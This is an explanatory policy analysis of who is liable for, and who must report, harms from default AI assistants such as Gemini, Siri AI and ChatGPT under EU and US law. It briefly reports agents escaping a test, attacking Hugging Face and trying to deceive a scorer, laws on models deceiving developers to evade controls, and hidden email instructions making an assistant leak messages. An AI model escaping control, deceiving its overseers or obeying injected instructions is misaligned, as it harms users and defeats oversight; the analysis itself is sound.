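Suppose a woman in Spain buys a new Samsung phone in 2027, after Spain has adopted the rules. She holds the power button and asks Gemini whether she can take a painkiller with her other medicine. Gemini wrongly tells her the combination is safe, and she spends a week in hospital and misses a month of work.

She could claim against Samsung as the phone's manufacturer. Gemini would count as a *component*, which can be software or an online service connected to the product, and Samsung is responsible for components that it integrates or allows others to supply. She could also claim against Google as the component's manufacturer. Because Samsung is based in South Korea, the company that imports the phone into the EU would be liable too.

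A mobile carrier that sold her the phone would be much less likely to have to pay. The directive calls such sellers "distributors", using the word in a narrower sense that excludes phone makers. They have to pay only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and they fail to name one, or their own supplier, within a month of being asked.

Samsung's liability depends on Gemini having come with the phone. If the woman had downloaded ChatGPT herself and received the same advice, she would normally have a claim only against OpenAI. A manufacturer isn't responsible for outside software merely because its device can run it or because the manufacturer recommended the brand. But it can be liable for an app it presents as part of the product, even if the customer has to download the app. The directive's example is a video app advertised with a smart television.

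EU law already makes a phone maker liable for an assistant it preinstalls, even if another company trained the model. The maker's liability to each injured customer doesn't depend on how many phones it sells, so a company that sells 10,000 a year has the same liability to each one as Samsung.

The hardest part of the claim may be showing that bad advice is a product defect. The directive treats software as a product but excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

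Google could argue that Gemini's answer is also just information. The woman's best reply is that Gemini generates a new answer each time it runs, whereas a newspaper prints what a person wrote. The directive covers damage that software causes "through its execution" and holds manufacturers responsible for designing products that can develop unexpected behaviour. Her argument seems stronger, because otherwise the directive would cover AI systems but exclude much of the harm chatbots can do. No court has yet decided the point. A claim would be easier if the assistant had acted, for example by changing the setting on a connected heater and starting a fire.

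If she gets past that obstacle, Google and Samsung still have some defences. A company isn't liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although countries can remove this defence for some products. The defence would be hard to use for a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, since testers would probably have found it in 300,000 conversations. A court may also reduce compensation if the woman was partly at fault. Google's advice to check important answers might help it argue that she should have asked a pharmacist, but the advice can't make a defective model safe.

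Neither company can rely on the liability limits in its terms of service, because the directive forbids contracts that reduce an injured person's rights. Samsung and Google would be *jointly and severally liable*, meaning she could collect the full amount from either. The company that paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law and their contract.

She could recover some kinds of loss and not others:

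| Loss | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Her medical bills and lost wages | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | If Spanish law allows it |
| Family photographs that Gemini deletes, with no backup | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Client files that Gemini deletes | No |
| A tour that Gemini books for the wrong week | No |
| Private messages that Gemini sends to a stranger | No |
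| A job she loses because Gemini falsely calls her a criminal | No |

A health insurer that has paid an injured person's hospital bill may be able to take over that part of the claim, so the public need not always bear the cost. Companies can't claim under the directive, so the BBC, whose name appeared beside Apple's false news summaries, would have had to use another area of law.

The result would be less certain for Siri AI. Apple sells it under its own name, so Apple counts as the manufacturer however much of the technology came from Google. Google could avoid liability as a component manufacturer if it proved that the defect came from Apple's design or instructions. An injured person could claim from Apple without settling that dispute first. For now, this has little practical effect on iPhones in the EU, because Apple has not released Siri AI on them.

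### The losses that remain uncovered

The two most important gaps are *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or damaged property, and harm to reputation. People can still sue under other laws, including contract, privacy, defamation and negligence law. Many of these require proof that the company did something wrong, which is hard to get when the evidence is inside a model.

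A second EU proposal, the Commission's AI Liability Directive of 2022, could have made claims for lost money or discrimination easier to prove, though it would not have made companies pay for every mistake. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

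The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to drop the proposal because member states were unlikely to agree, and it formally withdrew it that October. The announcement came just after US Vice-President JD Vance criticised European AI rules in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the proposal was already in trouble.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to bring back an AI liability law. Socialists and Greens want a new one, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI developers to the maker of an exploding phone charger. The new product liability rules already cover a phone or an AI system that physically injures someone, so a wrongly booked holiday or a false accusation would have been a better example of what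 is missing. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the EU's AI Act is enough. That law sets duties for AI companies and lets authorities fine them, but the fines don't compensate the person who lost money.

A small Canadian case shows that ordinary negligence law can sometimes fill this gap. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. It held that an airline is responsible for the information on its site, whether it comes from a web page or a chatbot. But the customer had a contract with Air Canada and had relied on the chatbot for information about the airline's own fares. A phone maker could more easily argue that it never promised accurate answers to questions unrelated to its own products.

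### Whether a chatbot is a product in the United States

US product liability law varies by state. As in the EU, it can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness, but it traditionally covers goods, not services or ideas. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech.

In an early test, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the company argued that the First Amendment protects what the chatbot writes and that, even if it doesn't, the company was supplying a service rather than a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but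 not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

Garcia complained about design choices, such as the lack of proper age checks. A claim about one wrong dose would be harder to separate from the content of the answer, and the injured woman in Spain would face a similar difficulty over information. A lawyer might instead argue that the developer failed to test medical answers or to stop the assistant from giving doses, which are also design decisions.

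The judge also let Garcia proceed against Google. A component supplier can be liable if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration makes the product defective. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the judge relied on allegations that Google had contributed technology to the app and given Character Technologies access to essential infrastructure. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

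At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or what part Google had played. The ruling is still useful to people suing a model developer over another company's product. For instance, an American injured by a fault in Siri AI could cite it in a claim against Google.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

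Even if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the claimant must still show that it caused the injury. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide in April 2025 and helped him plan it. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms by getting around safeguards.

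Terms of service can limit what a company pays, and OpenAI's defence shows that they also let a company describe a foreseeable use of its product as misuse. That argument is weaker when the company knew that many teenagers used the product and could have designed it for them.

In February 2026 a California court brought 12 cases against OpenAI together in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion for this order discussed eight cases, including *Raine*, and five of them concerned deaths, according to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The order lets one judge handle the cases' shared questions, but it doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable. The families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco in early December, according to KQED's *Families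 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

Bad medical advice is a simpler case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung. He will have to show that he relied on the advice, which chat logs can help establish, and he will need medical evidence that earlier treatment would have prevented or reduced the injury.

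Bystanders may have an even longer chain of events to prove. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. OpenAI can point to the attacker's decision and has raised a free-speech defence, which she disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. But bystanders have one advantage over users, because they never agreed to OpenAI's terms.

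### Section 230 and false answers about people

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It's the main reason people usually can't sue a search engine over a false statement on a website it links to.

In California's cases against social media companies, claimants have tried to avoid this protection by making claims about the design of the platforms. Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed these claims as long as they did not try to hold a company liable for allowing harmful content to exist, according to Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*. Her *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) notes that she had earlier rejected the claimants' product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue. In a parallel federal case,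 another judge allowed some of the product claims in *Order granting and denying in part* (2024).

AI answers fit Section 230 less well than links or users' posts, because the developer's model writes the text. If a false accusation appears in Google's AI Overview but on none of the pages it cites, Google will struggle to argue that somebody else provided it. Google has a better argument if the model accurately repeats a false statement from a website.

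A distributor may have a better defence than the developer. Samsung could argue that Google provided the answer and Samsung only supplied the means of reading it. No court has ruled on that argument. If it succeeded, the company that chose the default could be protected from a claim over the assistant's words even if the developer was not.

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI pointed out that the journalist knew the statement was false and that its terms warned about mistakes (Ballard Spahr, 2024). A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact after such warnings. A warning can therefore help defeat a defamation claim in the United States, although it can't cure a defect under the EU directive.

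That reasoning may be less persuasive for AI answers in search. Someone who opens ChatGPT has chosen to use a chatbot and sees its warnings, while an AI Overview appears above the results of an ordinary search. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, it will have the evidence of financial loss that Walters lacked.

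Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine, which used OpenAI's technology, confused him with a convicted terrorist of a similar name. The case came closest to testing whether a distributor is liable for a model's errors, but in October 2024 a federal judge sent it to private arbitration before any court ruled on that.

### The states' lawsuits

Eight US states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states' examples include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Iowa also objects to how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Later in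 October, Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Because these suits rely on consumer protection law, the states can focus on what OpenAI told the public. They generally don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused each injury, and financial harm counts too. But much of the money from such cases can go to the states rather than to the people who were hurt. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants rules for the whole industry. All these cases were at an early stage in December.

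A state could use the same approach against a distributor that advertised its default assistant as safe or reliable without good evidence. A distributor that installed the assistant but made no claims about it would be harder to pursue this way. This gives distributors a reason to advertise carefully, but not necessarily to test the model.

### Distributors that did not train the model

No US court is known to have held a distributor liable for harm caused by a preinstalled model that another company trained. *Garcia* raised the reverse question, whether a supplier of technology could be liable for harm caused by another company's app. A lawsuit over the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, a ChatGPT user, names Microsoft as well as OpenAI. It accuses Microsoft of approving the release of GPT-4o despite knowing that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests. That claim concerns Microsoft's alleged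 part in the release, so a ruling against Microsoft might not affect a phone maker that had no such role.

General product liability law offers a more direct route. In many US states, any business that sells a defective product can be liable, including a shop. In 2020, a California appeals court applied this principle to Amazon over an exploded laptop battery that another company had sold through Amazon's website. Amazon had taken the payment, and had stored and shipped the battery. Samsung has at least as much control over the phones it makes and sells with Gemini installed. A claimant would still have to persuade a court that Gemini, or the phone with Gemini installed, is a defective product. Some states also protect sellers that had no part in creating the defect.

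Congress is considering several approaches. In autumn 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and restrict contracts that limit a developer's liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish details about the models. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

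Under the AI LEAD Act, a company that deploys someone else's AI system would be liable as a developer mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. A phone maker that preinstalled an unmodified assistant would probably avoid that liability. In the EU, supplying the assistant as part of the phone would be enough to make the same phone maker liable.

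## Rules that already tie safety duties to reach

Compensation comes only after someone is harmed, but a few safety laws impose duties in advance, and only on services, models or companies above a certain size. The EU's Digital Services Act measures size by monthly users. The EU's AI Act bases its duties mainly on a system's purpose and the amount of computation used to train its model, while laws in California and New York use computation and revenue. None of these laws distinguishes between assistants people chose and assistants that were preinstalled on their phones.

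### Forty-five million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services handle illegal and harmful content. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission designates them. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

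OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The DSA requires this assessment at least once a year, and before a company adds a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. An independent auditor checks compliance every year. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study these risks, and other researchers can collect publicly accessible data.

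It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users are only part of its EU audience. When someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, the DSA's strictest rules cover the answer if ChatGPT looks it up, but may not if it answers from its training alone.

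The Commission has split a service this way before, designating Snapchat's social network but not its private messages. But the DSA also requires companies to assess systems related to the designated service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. Their reading seems reasonable, since the same model writes both kinds of answer and a fault in it could appear in either.

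AI answers in Google Search are a simpler case because the Commission designated Google Search in 2023, so Google has to consider AI Overviews when it assesses the search engine's risks. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using its right to data to investigate whether AI Overviews reduce clicks to news sites. Researchers could use the same right to study wrong health answers. But the DSA sets no deadline for reporting an individual wrong answer, so the liver-test errors of January 2026 would have been left to the next yearly assessment.

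ChatGPT was the first generative AI service the Commission designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The Gemini app had therefore not been designated by then, although it opens by default on many Android phones. Designation under the DSA depends on the kind of service and the number of users, regardless of how those users arrived. Samsung has no DSA duties for the power button on its phones, because a phone is neither an online platform nor a search engine.

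### Why an assistant is rarely "high-risk"

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for AI products on providers of *high-risk* systems, who have to manage risks, test for accuracy and security, keep records and allow for human oversight. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that EU safety law requires an outside body to check, or a safety component of one. It can also be meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets welfare benefits.

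A general assistant usually fits neither description, because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider gives it. Google doesn't offer Gemini as a tool for ranking job applicants, but an employer that turned it into one could take on the provider's duties. An assistant sold for diagnosing disease could count as a medical device, but an ordinary assistant stays in the same class even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

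EU safety law covers phones as radio equipment, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes it harder to argue that the law also covers the assistants on them. According to the regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience don't qualify, even when they are built into a regulated product.

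The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Computation first, users second

A separate part of the AI Act covers the models themselves. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses *systemic risk*, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk (EY, 2025).

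Annex XIII, the only part of the EU AI Act that counts users, lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model. One is a high impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, which the Commission presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex gives no figure.

These criteria fit default assistants poorly. A model developer might reach 100 million people through one phone maker, but the presumption would not apply because the phone maker would count as a single business customer. The Commission could still take the 100 million into account, but many people who read AI answers in a search engine haven't signed in, so they may not count as registered.

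Counting users matters less for now, because the leading models already exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations. It matters more for the lighter models that companies give to free users. If better training methods let a developer build a good everyday model with less computation, that model could fall below the threshold and still have more users than any other.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), a study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues argue that widely used models deserve attention. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which is closer to use than to availability. Their main concern is bias. A political slant that hardly matters in one answer could shift public opinion when repeated in millions of conversations, even if the model isn't advanced. They think wide use alone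 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are "almost certainly materialising right now".

The study proposes that every company offering a model through an app or to other developers should report each model's monthly users once the company's total passes a certain size. A regulator would then add up each model's figures across companies. Surveys wouldn't work, because most people don't know which model they are using. Reports from the model developer alone wouldn't work either, because one of its customers may be an app with millions of users. Apple would report how many people use Siri AI. Samsung might have nothing to report for Gemini, since Google runs the app that the button opens.

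Röttger and colleagues count only people who send more than a minimum number of requests, but they don't specify that minimum or the number of users that should trigger duties. The minimum would matter a great deal for a preinstalled assistant, which many people open once by accident. They concede that a user count would bring more companies under the rules and could distract regulators from the most dangerous capabilities. Some duties for systemic-risk models, such as protecting the model's files from theft, would do nothing about biased or mistaken answers.

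### Two duties to report serious incidents

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents under two separate rules, one for high-risk systems and one for systemic-risk models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on the high-risk rule doesn't cover the systemic-risk rule.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it finds a likely link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a *widespread infringement*, a breach of people's legal rights that affects several EU countries. The shorter limit for widespread infringements partly reflects how far a fault spreads, but it depends on the number of countries affected,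 not the number of people.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers little before December 2027 because the July amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Even then, it will mostly not cover general assistants.

The rule for models is therefore the important one for assistants. The Act itself says only that providers must report without undue delay. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply, adds time limits, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out:

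- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model;
- ten days for a death; and
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. It must still follow the Act, but it has not committed to these limits.

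Suppose a man dies after Gemini tells him the wrong dose of a heart medicine. If the Gemini model on his phone counts as a systemic-risk model, Google would have ten days to report the death after learning of it and having reason to suspect that the answer played a part. The deadline would be the same if the answer had killed 1,000 people.

The hardest part for Google may be learning of the death. Signatories of the Code agree to watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users, other companies and outsiders a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A hospital or a phone maker could report the death that way, but the Code doesn't require them to, because it binds only the developer. Google may never hear about the death if the man's family doesn't connect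 it with his phone.

Several of the faults that became public between 2024 and 2026 would probably not have counted as serious incidents. Apple's false headlines embarrassed the BBC but injured no one. The flaw in Copilot had no known victims. Google's wrong answers about liver tests would have counted only if someone had linked them to serious harm to a patient.

### Who supervises which assistant

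Before the July amendment, the Commission supervised general-purpose models while national authorities supervised most of the products built on them. A national authority could have investigated ChatGPT as a product while the Commission investigated the model inside it. The Council of the EU used ChatGPT as its example when explaining the proposed change.

The European Union's amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company or group develops both the system and the model, or if the system is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine under the DSA. The amendment's reasons for the second condition include the "reach, impact and potential" of these services to cause large harms to society.

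| Assistant | Likely supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | AI Office | Google makes the app and the model |
| AI answers in Google Search | AI Office | Google's own model, inside a very large search engine |
| ChatGPT | AI Office | OpenAI's own model, and a very large search engine itself |
| Copilot in Windows, when it runs on an OpenAI model | National authority | Different companies make the product and the model |
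| Copilot in Microsoft's Bing | AI Office | Bing is a very large search engine |
| Siri AI | Uncertain | Depends on whether Apple counts as the provider of the model |

Whether Apple counts as the provider of the models behind Siri AI may depend on how much computation it used to modify them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Neither Apple nor Google has given that figure for Siri's models.

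The first case has an exception for AI systems "related to" products covered by certain EU safety laws, including the law on radio equipment. A phone maker could argue that its own assistant is related to the phone and so falls under a national authority. That argument would be weaker for the Gemini app, which people can also use in a browser.

The AI Office can fine a company, inspect its premises, order it to keep documents and demand access to its systems. A single office with these powers is better placed than 27 national authorities to notice the same fault in several countries. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. That is a long time when an assistant has tens of millions of users, but the AI Office can also investigate without being asked.

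For assistants inside very large platforms and search engines, the company's DSA risk assessment comes first, and the AI Office can investigate afterwards. But officials may use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. A researcher's findings under the DSA could be public, but a damaging internal document might be available only to the officials enforcing the law under which it was obtained.

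The amendment changes who supervises these assistants but leaves most of the duties that apply to them unchanged. A default assistant that was not high-risk before July 2026 did not become high-risk simply because the AI Office took over its supervision.

### California and New York

In the United States, the main safety laws for advanced models are state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

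Both laws apply to a *frontier developer*, a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The heavier duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scope as identical apart from a few qualifications. Revenue is a rough guide to a company's resources but a less reliable one to how many people use its models, since a large developer could earn $500 million from a few business customers and a small one could offer a popular assistant for free.

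Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about *critical safety incidents*. California allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, and 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can be penalized up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

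These deadlines are short, but they cover very few of the faults an assistant is likely to have. In New York, a *catastrophic risk* must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. California's definition is nearly the same.

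If a default assistant told thousands of people to take the same wrong dose and 60 of them died, the deaths would meet the threshold. But wrong advice is none of those three things, so the developer would probably not have to report it under either law. Two other kinds of reportable incident, loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its files, require only one injury, but they don't cover wrong answers either.

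The incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, comes closer. Laws of this kind also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents tried to deceive a scorer, but they were taking part in a test, and lawyers could argue about whether it was designed to provoke such behaviour.

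Phone makers can't use these reports to compare suppliers, because California's *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law and New York exempts them from its own. New York will publish anonymous summaries once a year from January 2028. It will also accept reports from the public, so a user or a phone maker can report an incident that the developer has missed.

The federal government may yet override these laws. President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, days before New York's governor first signed RAISE, as National Law Review reports. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so overriding these would take an Act of Congress or a court ruling. Under RAISE, if a federal reporting rule is at least as strict, New York can let developers follow that rule and send the state a copy of their reports.

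### What a phone maker has to do

Samsung has almost no duties under these laws for a model that Google trained. RAISE does not separately regulate companies that deploy AI, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes, and SB 53 also focuses on developers.

Apple's position is more complicated because it builds on Google's technology. New York counts the computation used to train a model, including any later training that a developer adds to an earlier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. If Apple only fine-tuned a Gemini model, it would probably stay below that figure, and Google would still have to report any incident, though it might know little about it. According to a memo by New York's governor, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption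 Debate* (2025), a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its report if an unaffiliated company has modified the model.

In the EU, a company that sells an AI system under its own name is the system's provider, even if another company developed it for it. Apple is therefore the provider of Siri AI, and Google is the provider of the Gemini app on a Samsung phone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) applies a similar test to manufacturers that put their own name on AI inside a product. A provider has few duties unless its system is high-risk. Companies that merely pass a system on must check it and warn the authorities about dangers, but only if it is high-risk.

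Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a phone maker that learns attackers are using a weakness in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. This duty applies to phones it has already sold. Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the Act's first reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026.

If criminals were using hidden instructions in emails to make Gemini leak messages, Google would probably have to report the weakness as the maker of the app. Samsung might have to as well, if the weakness counted as part of its phone. This law wouldn't require either company to report that Gemini gives wrong doses, because nobody is attacking the phone.

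### Banks, medicines and dangerous products

Three older systems of regulation deal with similar problems. They use different triggers, and two of them put duties on companies that didn't make the product.

**Banks.** Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have made the world's most important banks hold extra capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, scores each bank by giving equal weight to its size, its links to other institutions, its complexity, its business across borders and how hard it would be to replace. A bank with 4 per cent of the total for large banks in every category scores 400 and must hold extra capital equal to 2 per cent of its risk-adjusted assets. If those assets come to €1 trillion, it needs another €20 billion.

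The extra requirement rises in steps from 1 to 3.5 per cent as a bank becomes more important. The DSA has a single large step, so a search engine that grows from 44 million to 46 million EU users can go from having none of the extra duties to having all of them. The banking score also combines size with other measures, including how hard a bank would be to replace. For an assistant, the equivalent would be how hard it would be for people to switch if the default failed.

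Trials of new medicines miss rare side effects because they include too few people, just as small tests miss rare model flaws. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of producing a case. Regulators approve medicines despite this limit and keep monitoring them afterwards. In the EU, the company that holds the approval must report every serious suspected side effect within 15 days. Suspicion is enough because one doctor's report can rarely prove that a medicine was to blame, but 50 similar reports may reveal a pattern.

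The company must also send regular safety reviews, which include sales and an estimate of how many patients have taken the medicine, so regulators can tell whether 50 reports are a lot. Ten reports of bad advice would be more alarming from an assistant with 10,000 users than from one with 100 million, but the AI Act's incident rules don't require regular figures on use. In the United States, a company named on a medicine's label as its distributor must also report serious, unexpected side effects. It can do this by passing what it knows within five days to the company that holds the approval.

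**Dangerous products.** US law requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers of consumer products to report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. A company must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product could be seriously hazardous. If it isn't sure, it can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. A shop that hears from three customers that a heater has caught fire can't wait for the manufacturer to act unless it knows that the commission has already been properly informed.

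This duty depends on what the shop knows, not on how many heaters it has sold or whether it could have found the defect. Phone makers also hear from customers, so the same approach could apply to them. It is unclear whether the US regulator would treat bad advice from a preinstalled assistant as a defect in the phone. EU product-safety law likewise requires sellers to tell the manufacturer about accidents, but it is also unclear whether that covers bad advice.

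### Where the duties fall

| Rule | Trigger | Party bound | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users, then designation | Online platform or search engine | Assess and reduce risks, undergo audits, give researchers data | Four months after designation |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Purpose of the system | Provider of the system | Report serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days |
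| AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Provider of the model | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Company that trained the model | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
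| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | As in California | Company that trained the model | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Attackers exploit a weakness | Manufacturer, including phone makers | Report the weakness | First warning within 24 hours |
| Extra bank capital | Score for size and importance | Bank | Hold more capital | Continuous |
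| Monitoring of medicines (EU) | Approval of the medicine | Company that holds the approval | Report serious suspected side effects | 15 days |
| Product safety (US) | Information about a serious hazard | Manufacturer, distributor and retailer | Report the hazard | 24 hours |

The DSA's duties depend on the number of users, but it sets no deadline for reporting a fault. The laws that do set deadlines for faulty models depend mainly on computation or purpose. A small, free model that answers millions of health questions could fall below the computation thresholds. None of these special duties would then apply until the model became part of a very large search engine or platform, or drew the Commission's attention under Annex XIII.

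A company that distributes another company's model has the fewest duties. It may have to report a cyberattack on the phone, but none of these AI laws requires it to test a general assistant's model before choosing it or to pass on complaints about dangerous answers. By comparison, US retailers have to do more when they learn that a heater is dangerous.

Distributors and users also have no right to know when an assistant's model changes. New York will require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, giving the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers won't have to name the phones and apps that will run the model.

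## Arguments for and against heavier duties on default assistants

The case for giving distributors heavier duties has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Defaults bring a model to people who did not choose it.
2. Those people are less able to judge or avoid its flaws.
3. The distributor can prevent harm cheaply.
4. Competition and liability do not give the distributor enough reason to do so.
5. Distribution power should therefore carry added duties.

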